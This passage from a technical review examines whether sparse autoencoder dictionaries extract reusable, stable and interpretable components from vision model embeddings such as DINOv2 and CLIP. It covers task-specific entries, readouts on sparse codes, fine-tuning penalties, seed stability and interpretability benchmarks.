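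Fel and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, for linear readouts, no measure predicts how the score changes when an entry is deleted better than the entry's average contribution. But an entry with a large average contribution may not help to tell images apart, because an entry that is equally active everywhere changes every image's score by the same amount. Three of the 32,000 entries were roughly of this kind. They were active across the whole data set and indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image.

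The measure also applies to readouts already trained on the dense embedding. It shows which entries could account for their scores, but not whether a readout for a new task could learn an equally good rule from those entries alone.

### Which entries each task uses

Fel and colleagues compared readouts for three tasks: classifying ImageNet photographs, labelling the regions of a scene (segmentation), and estimating how far away each part of a scene is (depth estimation). The readouts used different sets of dictionary entries, often with little overlap. Classification used the widest range, followed by segmentation and then depth estimation. This ranking partly reflects the number of outputs, because a readout for 1,000 classes has many more sets of weights than one that predicts a single distance.

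The 50 most important entries for segmentation all responded along the outlines of objects, so almost all of them would be easy to describe. For depth, the researchers removed particular visual cues from images, for example by blurring away shadows or distorting perspective, and recorded which entries changed. The entries formed three main groups, one responding to perspective lines, one to shadows and gradual changes in lighting, and one to sudden changes in fine detail, though many entries responded to a mixture. DINOv2 developed these components without being trained on depth labels.

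For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important entries for classification was active almost everywhere in the image except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. They hid random parts of the images thousands of times and found that the entries depended mainly on the animal. When the animal was removed, the entries stopped responding, even though the places where they had been active were still visible. A person who looked only at where such an entry responds would probably mistake one of the most useful entries for its class for a background detector.

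The lack of overlap suggests that DINOv2 is useful for many tasks partly because it holds different groups of components for different purposes, rather than a few components that serve every task. This fits the argument by Bengio and colleagues that different tasks depend on different factors. It also means that a component's usefulness for one task is a poor guide to whether it will be useful for a very different one.

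These three tasks are a demanding test of sharing because they require very different kinds of output. Two classification tasks with different categories would better show whether, for example, an entry for wheels helps recognise both bicycles and tractors.

The 100 most important entries for each task also pointed in more similar directions than randomly chosen ones, and most of their variation lay in a few dimensions. A task might therefore need fewer separate pieces of information than it has important entries.

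### Concepts as regions

An SAE treats a concept as a direction, so moving further along it always means more of the concept. This works best when most directions are nearly perpendicular. Fel and colleagues found several signs that DINOv2's embeddings do not quite fit these assumptions. During training, the dictionary entries became more aligned with each other than random directions are. Some pairs, such as the entries for white shirts and black shirts, pointed in almost opposite directions. Within a single image, the patch tokens formed a smooth, low-dimensional cloud, even after the researchers removed information about each patch's position.

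They propose that a token is instead a sum of several mixtures. Each mixture is a weighted average of a few landmarks called archetypes, with positive weights that add up to 1. One mixture might place a token near "rabbit" among animals, another near "brown" among colours, and another near "fluffy" among textures.

Suppose the animal landmarks are rabbit at (0, 0) and fox at (4, 0), and the colour landmarks are white at (0, 0) and brown at (0, 2). A token that is three-quarters rabbit and one-quarter fox gets (1, 0) from the animal mixture. If its colour is halfway between white and brown, the colour mixture adds (0, 1), so the token is (1, 1). The possible tokens fill a rectangle, with the fully brown ones along its top edge. Moving a token beyond that edge produces a vector that no image would give, not a browner token.

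This structure could arise from attention, the operation that lets each token in a transformer collect information from the others. An attention layer has several heads, each of which outputs a weighted average of vectors, with positive weights that add up to 1. The layer then transforms these averages linearly and adds them together. Fel and colleagues proved that the output must therefore be a sum of such mixtures. The proof covers only attention and linear steps, but a transformer also contains non-linear layers.

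The evidence from real embeddings is preliminary, as Fel and colleagues stress. A straight line from one token to another soon reached vectors unlike any real token, but a path through neighbouring tokens stayed close to real ones. They also rebuilt tokens as mixtures of archetypes, and with as few as ten archetypes per image, the error was lower than the SAE's. But the archetypes had an advantage because they were adapted to each image, while the SAE has to describe every image with the same dictionary. Archetypes adapted to one image are also not directly reusable on others.

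Regions would make components harder to identify. In the rectangle example, adding (1, 1) to both animal landmarks and subtracting it from both colour landmarks leaves every possible token unchanged, so the embeddings alone are not enough to locate the landmarks. Fel and colleagues also prove that less trivial ambiguities exist, and suggest using the network's attention weights and earlier layers to resolve them.

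However, regions don't necessarily prevent reuse. A linear readout can separate the brown half of the rectangle from the white half. An SAE could also find a useful direction towards brown, even if it did not describe the region's shape correctly.

### Training readouts on the sparse code

Olson and colleagues tested the entries more directly by training new linear readouts on sparse codes. They trained SAEs on ImageNet embeddings from DINOv2, CLIP and a ResNet, giving each SAE eight times as many entries as the embedding had units. They then trained two readouts to recognise the 1,000 ImageNet classes, one on the original embedding and the other on the sparse code.

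The tests used the usual photographs and four other sets of images that share classes with ImageNet but look different. ImageNet-V2 contains newly collected photographs, and ImageNet-Sketch contains pencil sketches. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs chosen because they are difficult to classify, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

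| Readout trained on | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 embedding | 83.23 | 75.00 | 62.18 | 58.19 | 75.15 |
| DINOv2 sparse code | 83.84 | 75.46 | 63.38 | 61.83 | 66.31 |
| CLIP embedding | 79.67 | 70.16 | 53.50 | 42.07 | 57.54 |
| CLIP sparse code | 81.85 | 72.54 | 53.83 | 39.56 | 55.77 |
| ResNet embedding | 80.14 | 68.61 | 28.75 | 5.00 | 27.34 |
| ResNet sparse code | 78.28 | 66.38 | 25.37 | 2.61 | 23.21 |

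For DINOv2, the sparse code improved results on four of the five tests, most of all on ImageNet-A. But on artistic images the score fell by almost nine percentage points, more than twice the largest gain. Results for CLIP were also mixed, and for the ResNet the sparse code did worse on every test. Across the four altered sets, the sparse code did better in five of the twelve comparisons and worse in seven. Olson and colleagues nevertheless present the results as showing that SAEs improve generalisation to unfamiliar images. They suggest that the ResNet did badly because it was trained only on ImageNet, which made its embeddings less general.

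The gains also have other possible explanations. The readout of the sparse code has eight times as many weights. The encoder's selection step is non-linear, so this readout can separate classes that no linear readout of the embedding could. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning, which they lacked the computing power to try, might have improved the readouts of the original embeddings. However, width alone does not seem to explain the gains, because when they removed the sparsity penalty but kept the larger code, accuracy was similar to that of the original embeddings.

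Filus and Pokuciński's results are less favourable. They trained readouts on 54 SAE codes to recognise the 100 classes of a smaller ImageNet collection. For all three models they studied, the original embedding beat every code.

| Model | Original embedding | Best sparse code |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 93.08% | 92.36% |
| CLIP | 89.83% | 88.24% |
| BLIP2 | 96.49% | 95.47% |

Accuracy fell slightly for the best codes but sharply for some of the sparsest. With ten active entries, CLIP's accuracy was between 56% and 72%. Filus and Pokuciński trained every readout for at most 25 passes, which may have disadvantaged the longer codes because they have more weights to fit. But the accuracies are consistent with the trade-off in reconstruction, where the CLIP codes with ten active entries also lost the most information.

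Neither comparison tested the conditions under which Lachapelle and colleagues found a large saving, because both gave the readouts many labelled images and did not require them to select only a few entries.

Olson and colleagues did find some entries that could support very short rules, but they were rare. They looked for entries whose active classes matched a broader category in WordNet, which arranges concepts in a hierarchy. Of 491,520 entries from all layers of DINOv2, 479, or about one in a thousand, were active for more than 99% of the classes in such a category, compared with six of the same number of random directions. The categories included whales, warships and woodwind instruments. An entry that responds to all the whales in ImageNet, and only to them, could support a whale detector with a single weight.

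### Adapting CLIP to new tasks

If an embedding already holds the components that a new task needs, adapting the network should mostly change how the task uses them. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this on CLIP in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*. CLIP can classify an image without a trained readout by comparing the image's vector with the vectors of captions such as "a photo of a dog", so the caption vectors serve as the readout weights.

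Lim and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 49,152 entries on the second-to-last layer of CLIP's image encoder. Replacing that layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction lowered ImageNet accuracy from 68.25% to 64.82%, so the dictionary preserved most of the information used for classification. Removing the entries that were most often active for a class greatly reduced accuracy, while removing the same number of random entries had little effect.

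They then compared CLIP before and after adaptation with MaPLe, which leaves all the network's weights unchanged. MaPLe learns a few extra tokens from a small number of labelled images and feeds them into the image and caption networks. For each class in 11 data sets, they counted the entries that stayed among the most active after adaptation, those that joined this group, and those that left it. The table gives the average counts per class for five of the data sets, using the classes MaPLe was trained on.

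| Data set | Highly active before and after | Newly active | No longer active | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 11.25 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 92.6% | 97.5% |
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 69.9% | 73.8% |
| DTD (textures) | 8.85 | 1.68 | 0.32 | 53.1% | 75.2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.90 | 4.10 | 0.50 | 42.6% | 73.1% |

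On the flower photographs, accuracy rose by almost 32 percentage points while the most active entries barely changed. Lim and colleagues concluded that adaptation mostly connects existing concepts to the right classes. EuroSAT was the clearest exception. Its satellite images look very different from ordinary photographs, and about four entries per class became highly active only after adaptation.

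However, the experiment's design favours this conclusion in two ways. MaPLe leaves the network's weights fixed, which limits how much the image representation can change. The SAE also learned its dictionary from the original CLIP, so any new direction in the adapted network would have appeared as a mixture of old entries or as reconstruction error.

The new connections also did not always help with classes that MaPLe had not been trained on. On such classes in EuroSAT, accuracy fell from 62.4% to 55.8%. The components were still there, but the adaptation had learned to use them in a way that suited only the training classes.

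### Keeping the dictionary during fine-tuning

Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP and then applied its dictionary to a version of CLIP whose whole image network had been fine-tuned on ImageNet. Only 19% of the originally active entries were still active, and the dictionary's reconstruction error was larger than the variance of the new embeddings.

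A rotation alone could have caused this. But Morelli and colleagues also compared the two networks using CKA, a similarity score that equals 1 when embeddings differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale. The score had fallen to 0.40, so fine-tuning had changed how the images' embeddings were arranged relative to one another.

To prevent this, they developed a method called SAE-FT, which adds two penalties to the training loss. Let $\Delta a$ be the change in an image's embedding and $\Delta s$ the change in its sparse code. One penalty is

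$$\Big\lVert \Delta a - \sum_j \Delta s_j\, d_j \Big\rVert^2,$$

which is small when the change in the code accounts for the change in the embedding. The other penalises any entry that is active after fine-tuning but was not active for that image before. The network can still make existing entries stronger or weaker without incurring the second penalty. In one example, the original CLIP mistook a pirate ship for a schooner, another kind of sailing ship. Entries for both were active, with the schooner entry stronger. After SAE-FT, both were still active, but the pirate ship entry was stronger and the answer was correct.

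Morelli and colleagues compared SAE-FT with a much simpler method that penalises only $\lVert \Delta a \rVert^2$, the squared distance each embedding moves. The table's last column is the average accuracy on the same four altered versions of ImageNet that Olson and colleagues used. The accuracies for ordinary fine-tuning come from an earlier publication.

| Method | Active entries kept | CKA | ImageNet | Altered versions |
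|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100% | 1.00 | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 19% | 0.40 | 81.3% | 59.1% |
| Simple distance penalty | 67% | 1.00 | 82.8% | 64.5% |
| SAE-FT | 78% | 0.99 | 82.9% | 64.6% |

Both penalties greatly improved accuracy on the altered images, and the resulting accuracies differed by only 0.1 percentage points. The distance penalty uses no dictionary and would not change if the embedding were rotated. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping the embeddings close to their original positions, which doesn't require identifying components.

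SAE-FT had a clearer advantage on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras. On images from unfamiliar conditions, it scored 38.1, against 34.7 for the distance penalty, on a measure that weights every species equally. The result varied by about 1.6 points between training runs. The original CLIP did very badly on this data set, so the network had to change more, which may favor a penalty that allows large changes in strength. On satellite images of land use, the two methods scored the same.

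### Whether the components were already there

A dictionary that reconstructs an embedding well might still miss the components that the network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with artificial embeddings, each built from about 20 of 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Some directions were common and others rare, as seems true of real networks. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. The standard top-$k$ type recovered 43% of the true directions, and the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. One of these three used the same batch-wise selection as the DINOv2 dictionary but did not require its entries to be averages of real embeddings.

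An SAE's dictionary may be hard to reuse for a specialised task that depends on something rare in the SAE's training images. A dictionary learned from ImageNet, for example, might have no entry for a particular sign of disease, even if a readout of the original embedding could detect it.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a language model, Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of 73,728 fixed random directions. They then looked for the single entry that best distinguished examples of a concept, such as a sentiment or a programming language. In one comparison, the best entries from the random dictionary were right 70% of the time, the same as those from a fully trained one. In such a large dictionary, some entries will match a concept by chance, so finding a useful entry does not show that the SAE has discovered one of the network's own components. The comparison also implies that a random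 direction, chosen before the task was known, could be reused for a simple task about as well as a learned one.

Embeddings from vision models linked to language can also be described using named concepts. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) object that SAE entries are named only after they have been learned, when the labels may be too broad or too simple. Their method, GRACE, starts with a vocabulary of common words from image captions. It compares an image's embedding with each word's vector, selects the relevant words, and replaces the embedding with a rotated weighted average of their vectors. Training encourages the new embeddings to be as similar to each other as the originals were.

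GRACE's embeddings kept most of the original embeddings' performance and exceeded it on some tasks. Much of the information needed for these tasks can therefore be expressed in words that people chose in advance. But this does not show that the words are necessary, since the original embeddings worked without them.

The evidence suggests that dense embeddings hold components that later tasks can use. Existing dictionary entries for CLIP were enough to account for large gains on new classes, and DINOv2 contained depth cues it had not been trained to find. Extracting the components is a separate step that usually loses some information, and so far it has not given new tasks a consistent advantage over reading the dense embedding directly. The missing experiment would give both the dense and dictionary readouts only a few dozen labelled images and limit the dictionary readout to a few entries.

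## Whether extracted components keep one meaning

A rule that uses entry 512 of a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) dictionary is reusable only if that entry has a fixed meaning, which training does not guarantee. The entry may exist only because of the random initialization used in training. Its response to one part of an image may depend on the rest of the image, or it may fit no description that a person could apply to new images. Researchers have tested each possibility, some on vision models and some on language models.

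### Pairing the entries of two dictionaries

A number called the seed determines an SAE's random starting weights. Two SAEs with different seeds list their entries in different orders, so a comparison has to pair the entries up first. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine between two entries' directions, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine. Suppose two small dictionaries, A and B, have these cosines:

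| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total of 1.15. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.50, so the algorithm selects that pairing, and only A2 and B1 have a close partner. If each entry were matched to its nearest neighbour instead, A1 and A2 would both be matched to B1, and both would seem to have a counterpart.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, applied this method to language models. They matched entries between SAEs twice, once by their dictionary vectors and once by their encoder weights. An entry counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two SAEs with about 33,000 entries each, trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M with the same text in the same order, shared only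 42% of their entries. On the larger Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 entries shared 30%. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's entries had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Two directions can pass the cosine cutoff of 0.7 and still differ in meaning. In the four-image world, the colour direction and the rotated direction $u$ have a cosine of 0.71, so they would count as shared, although $u$ is zero for half the images and colour is never zero. But the measured cosines mostly fell into a high group and a low group, so the exact cutoff matters less in practice than this example suggests.

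Larger dictionaries shared a smaller proportion of their entries, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than top-$k$ SAEs. Earlier work on GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries and an L1 penalty, had found more than 90% of entries in common.

Paulo and Belrose also had a language model describe each entry and scored how well the description predicted when the entry was active. Entries that recurred across more seeds scored higher on average, but many entries without a counterpart also scored well. One such entry responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1, although its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10.

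*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial defence, also from language models. The stable entries carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the embeddings and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable entries had little effect individually, and most responded to rare surface forms in the text, but as a group they lay in subspaces that recurred across seeds. Two SAEs may therefore cover the same plane with different axes, as the property code and the rotated code do. This difference would affect a sparse readout more than a dense one.

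### The archetypal remedy

Vision dictionaries have the same problem. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on several vision models, changing only the seed between runs. They measured stability by pairing the entries of two dictionaries as closely as possible and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs, so 1 means identical dictionaries. Top-$k$ SAEs on DINOv2 scored 0.54. They interpret this to mean that roughly half the concepts survived and half were replaced, but the score could also mean that every entry had rotated by about 57 degrees.

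Their remedy is to tie the entries to the data. They group the embeddings into 32,000 clusters, whose centres form the rows of a matrix $C$, and define the dictionary as

$$D = WC + \Lambda.$$

The weights in each row of $W$ are non-negative and add up to 1, so each row of $WC$ is a weighted average of cluster centres. The term $\Lambda$ allows each entry to deviate slightly from this average. Only $W$, $\Lambda$ and the encoder change during training. The table compares dictionaries of 2,000 entries for DINOv2. Convex NMF, an older method, also builds its entries from data points.

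| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
| Top-$k$ SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

The archetypal SAE seemed to combine the stability of the older method with the accuracy of the newer one. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found a simpler explanation for the stability. The clustering gives the same centres every time and $W$ starts as the identity matrix, so all the archetypal runs start with the same dictionary, whereas the ordinary SAEs in the comparison start with different ones. The archetypal dictionaries may agree after training only because training did not move their entries far.

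To separate the two explanations, Brzozowski and Chung tracked the distance between two dictionaries throughout training on Pythia, a language model. They defined distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity between each entry and its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, averaged over entries. The distance between archetypal dictionaries stayed at zero with the shared start. With random starts, it fell to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens of text, compared with about 0.17 for ordinary top-$k$ SAEs. Independent runs therefore converged more slowly under the archetypal constraint.

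Brzozowski and Chung also object to measuring cosines from the origin when the embeddings lie far from it. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves them pointing in opposite directions. In DINOv2, the average cosine between cluster centres dropped from 0.30 to about zero when Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean. Fel and colleagues state that they standardised the embeddings, which would have removed the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. Their main objection does not depend on this point.

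The criticism also applies to the 32,000-entry DINOv2 dictionary in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, which builds its entries from cluster centres in the same way. Anyone who starts from the same centres may be able to reproduce the entries, which has practical value. But that reproducibility is not evidence that the network uses those directions.

Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether archetypal dictionaries have other advantages, and Fel and colleagues report one that matters for reuse. They compared dictionary entries with the directions that trained classifiers use for their classes. For a vision transformer and dictionaries of 32,000 entries, the average similarity between each class direction and its closest entry was 0.50 in the best archetypal dictionary and 0.29 in the top-$k$ one. An entry close to a class direction allows a short rule for that class. The comparison covers only classes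 the network had learned to recognise, not new tasks.

In a second test, each image was a collage of four objects, and a single entry had to indicate whether a given object was present. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE was right 94% of the time and the top-$k$ SAE 81%. The object sets had 9 to 20 members, so if the objects were equally common, always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80% of the time. The top-$k$ result may be little better than that.

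### Carrying an edit to another seed

Two entries can point the same way and still be active on different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what paired entries do in two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed an entry's contribution from every token at one layer, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the change $\delta$ in the model's output. Removing the entry's partner from another seed's SAE gave a second change, $\delta'$. The error is

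$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

with both sums taken over the same images, and a pair passes if the error is at most 0.25. A second change with the right direction but only half the size would just pass.

Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings and sampled 128 entries from each SAE. Pairing every sampled entry with its partner in each of the other four SAEs gave 2,560 pairs per setting.

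| Model and layer | Entries in each SAE | Pairs that pass | Entries that pass in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

In a preliminary run on layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 entries, 41% of pairs passed. Agreement was much higher with the dictionary halved, consistent with what Paulo and Belrose found for language models. When Li shuffled the partners among trained entries, none of 4,608 pairs passed, so the test was not so lenient that pairs passed by chance.

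Similar directions were not enough. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 pairs had cosines above 0.7 for both the entries and their encoder weights, and 208 of them failed. A formula for the disagreement at the edited layer shows why:

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine between the two entries, $r$ is the ratio of their strengths, and $\rho$ measures how closely their activity matches from token to token. If the directions and strengths are identical but $\rho$ is 0.8, the disagreement is $1 + 1 - 1.6 = 0.4$, which is above the limit of 0.25. Comparing the disagreement with this limit wrongly predicted the outcome of the full test for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. Researchers can therefore check most pairs without running the later layers.

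Li also tested whether a missing entry reappears as a mixture of several entries in the other SAE. Even a weighted sum of every entry in the other SAE, fitted to imitate the original, raised the number of successes only from 304 to 345 in the hardest setting and from 1,790 to 1,852 in the easiest. This gives little support in vision to the defence that unstable entries are different axes for the same plane. It does not rule out the idea, because two SAEs can cover the same plane with entries that are active on different tokens, and a fixed weighted sum cannot correct for that. Another part of the defence had more support, because entries that passed in all the other SAEs usually reconstructed more of the layer's variance than random sets of the same size.

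Li tried to name each entry after the type of object it responded to, using the object outlines in COCO, a collection of labelled photographs. More than nine in ten entries got no name, so the experiment could not show whether the paired entries kept their meaning for people. In the few pairs where both entries had names, the names almost always matched, including in 29 of the 30 that failed the removal test. Two entries can therefore share a label such as "dog" and still affect the network differently.

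Li trained the SAEs on only 4,000 images and used an L1 penalty, so the percentages may not hold for the large top-$k$ dictionaries in other vision studies.

### Agreement between models

If sparse entries capture real properties of images, different models should find similar ones. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) tested this in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, using 30 types of embedding from vision, text and combined models. They used images and captions from COCO and trained a top-$k$ SAE with 16,384 entries for each type. To compare two models, they listed each item's ten nearest neighbours in both and measured overlap as the fraction of neighbours the two lists shared.

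The overlap was usually higher for the sparse codes than for the dense embeddings they came from. The gain was clearest between image models and text models, and most exceptions were pairs of models that take the same kind of input. When Bangachev and colleagues compared the dense embeddings, masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, had unusually low overlap with other models. Most of that gap disappeared with the sparse codes.

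They explain this by supposing that an object has the same few attributes whichever model processes it, but that the strength and direction of each attribute differ between models. Selecting a few entries keeps the list of attributes and discards some of the differences. They also found that subtracting the average embedding, without using an SAE, increased the overlap for every pair of models, so some of the sparse codes' advantage may come from removing what all the items have in common.

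Neighbour overlap also gives no information about single entries, because reordering or rotating a code leaves every item's neighbours the same. In a separate test, Bangachev and colleagues paired the entries of two models by how often they were active on the same items. The match was better than in shuffled data by thousands of standard deviations. This rules out chance, but even a weak relationship could produce that result in such a large sample. It does not show that a rule written for one model's entries would work on another's.

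Researchers can also build shared entries deliberately. Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025), in *SPARC*, trained a joint SAE on the vision model DINO and on CLIP's image and text networks. The SAE adds up the three networks' scores for each entry and keeps the same top entries for all of them. Training also rewards each network's code for reconstructing the other networks' embeddings. SPARC scored 0.80 on a measure of how far the networks' concepts overlap, where 1 is complete agreement, compared with 0.22 for an earlier joint SAE. Part of the agreement follows from the design, which forces the networks to use the same entries for the same image. The result shows that engineers can give several models a common set of components, which is useful for reuse, but it does not show that the models already had one.

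### Dependence on the surrounding image

Within one model, an entry might respond to a patch's content or to the scene around it. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) measured this in *Beyond Semantics* for SAEs on CLIP's image network. For each entry, they took the five images that activated it most and made two crops of each, shifted by one patch horizontally and vertically. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, but at different positions and with slightly different surroundings.

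They then mapped where the entry was active on the shared patches and rescaled each map to add up to 1. The earth mover's distance is the least total movement that turns one map into the other. The Contextual Dependency Score is this distance divided by the diagonal of the shared area, averaged over the five images. In one version of CLIP, the shared area is 13 by 13 patches, with a diagonal of 18.4 patches. If all of an entry's activity moves from one patch to another five patches away, the score for that image is 5/18.4, or 0.27. The researchers classed entries scoring above 0.14 as context-dependent for this model. They set each model's cutoff in the gap between a large group of low scores and smaller groups of high ones.

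To see which entries matter for tasks, they subtracted one group's contribution at a time from the embeddings and trained new linear readouts. The last three columns show ImageNet accuracy in per cent.

| CLIP version | Context-dependent entries | Original embedding | Without context-dependent entries | Without local entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16 | 29% | 74.8 | 75.5 | 64.9 |
| L/14 | 15% | 80.8 | 81.3 | 78.3 |
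| L/14, larger images | 32% | 80.7 | 82.1 | 82.9 |

Most entries stayed with the same image content, which supports the idea that their meaning is fixed. Tasks that need local detail depended heavily on these local entries. On a scene-labelling test, removing them lowered the score from 25–27 to 12–15, while removing the context-dependent entries changed it by less than one point.

The context-dependent entries were still useful. In the version with larger images, the embedding without local entries gave the highest accuracy of all. An entry may reliably represent a property of the whole scene even though the patch that carries it changes. Its meaning could then be fixed for the image but not for any position, so a readout could use it to recognise a beach but not to find the sand. But Ro and colleagues also found that some of these entries responded to images with little in common, and their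 score does not distinguish such entries from those that reliably represent a scene property. Features also often move between layers early in a vision transformer's training and settle later, according to *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026).

### Scoring explanations automatically

An entry might be stable in all these ways and still mean nothing to people. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted a test from language models, the autointerpretability score, to vision. It has five steps:

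1. Train an SAE on the patch embeddings of a vision model.
2. Divide each image into a four-by-four grid and have a captioning model describe every square.
3. Find the ten images that activate an entry most. Give a language model the captions and activation levels for five of them, and ask what the entry responds to.
4. Give a language model this explanation with the captions of the other five images and of five random ones, and ask it to predict the activation in every square.
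5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

A score of 1 would mean the explanation predicted the pattern perfectly. This measure is close to this report's definition of interpretable, because it requires both a description and successful predictions on new images.

The researchers compared the method with 16 people, who explained two entries and predicted their activity on 20 images. The language model's explanations were similar to theirs, "branches" and "water". The entry was inactive in six of the images. Across the other 14, the model's scores and the people's had a correlation of 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be weak or strong. Both entries were easy to name, so the comparison provides little evidence about how the method handles entries that people find hard to explain.

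Chiaburu and colleagues tested 27 combinations of three SAE designs, three vision models and three image collections. Every SAE explained at least 89% of the variance in the embeddings, but the average autointerpretability score ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43, so good reconstruction did not guarantee entries that a language model could explain.

The usual measures of interpretability also did not correlate well with each other. The monosemanticity score, which is high when the images that activate an entry resemble each other, had no clear correlation with the autointerpretability score. Neither correlated strongly with reconstruction, sparsity or the similarity between dictionary entries. Only three pairs of measures had correlations stronger than 0.6, and two of those were the opposite of what was expected. For example, sparser codes came with dictionaries whose entries were more alike,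 although in the theory behind SAEs, sparse codes should come with nearly perpendicular entries.

These correlations compare whole SAEs, and they rest on only three designs. Two measures could rank the SAEs differently and still identify the same entries within one SAE as clear. As Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge, a low autointerpretability score may also arise because a caption omits the detail that activates an entry. However, shuffling the captions reduced one SAE's score from 0.35 to about zero, so the captions did carry relevant information.

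### Human annotations as a benchmark

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared SAE entries for CLIP and DINOv2 with attributes that people had already marked, instead of using generated explanations. An SAE may divide one human concept among several entries, so their method can match a group of entries to one attribute. It selects the entry that best fits the attribute, sets aside the images that entry accounts for, and looks for another entry that fits the remaining images. It repeats this until adding an entry no longer improves the match.

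Suppose ten birds have striped bellies, and one entry is active on six of them and another on the other four. Neither is active on any other bird. The F1 score measures how well entries match the attribute, penalising both missed birds and false alarms. The entries score 0.75 and 0.57 separately, but 1 together. In the actual tests, groups consistently matched the attributes better than single entries did. When a concept needs a group, a readout needs several weights to use it, so sparse rules save fewer weights than they would if one entry were enough.

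An entry could still match an attribute only because that attribute tends to occur with another. Klotz and colleagues therefore generated pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. Entries matched to stripes should become active in the second image, and those matched to plain bellies should become inactive. Larger dictionaries matched the annotations better but tended to do worse on this test, so the researchers recommend dictionaries of moderate size. Larger dictionaries also agreed less between seeds. An entry that perfectly tracks a property nobody annotated cannot score well on either test.

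### Comparison with random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues also ran their comparison with random dictionaries on other standard tests for language models. They trained one version of the SAE with the dictionary frozen at its random starting values and another with the encoder frozen instead. In a third version, the dictionary could change, but each entry had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

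| Test on language models | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A high score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the network's own components. The researchers suggest that training may improve reconstruction mostly through small adjustments to the starting directions. If so, this would also help explain why different seeds give different dictionaries. All these numbers come from language models. The researchers checked CLIP only by eye, which doesn't measure how large the difference would be for a vision model.

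Two of the vision studies partly address this. Klotz and colleagues report that their matching and image-pair scores were the only ones they tested that reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones. But a completely untrained SAE is a weaker baseline than one with only its dictionary frozen. Li did use SAEs with frozen random dictionaries, and none of the 3,200 pairs in any setting passed the removal test. This was almost certain to happen, since a random direction in a space of several hundred dimensions is unlikely to lie close to a learned one. The result confirms that learned entries agree with each other more than expected by chance, but not that they would work better than random ones on a new task.

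### What instability means for reuse

Disagreement between dictionaries trained with different seeds does not rule out reuse, because an engineer can train one dictionary, store it with the network and fit every later readout to it. Entry 512 then has the same weights for every task, even if no other training run would have produced it.

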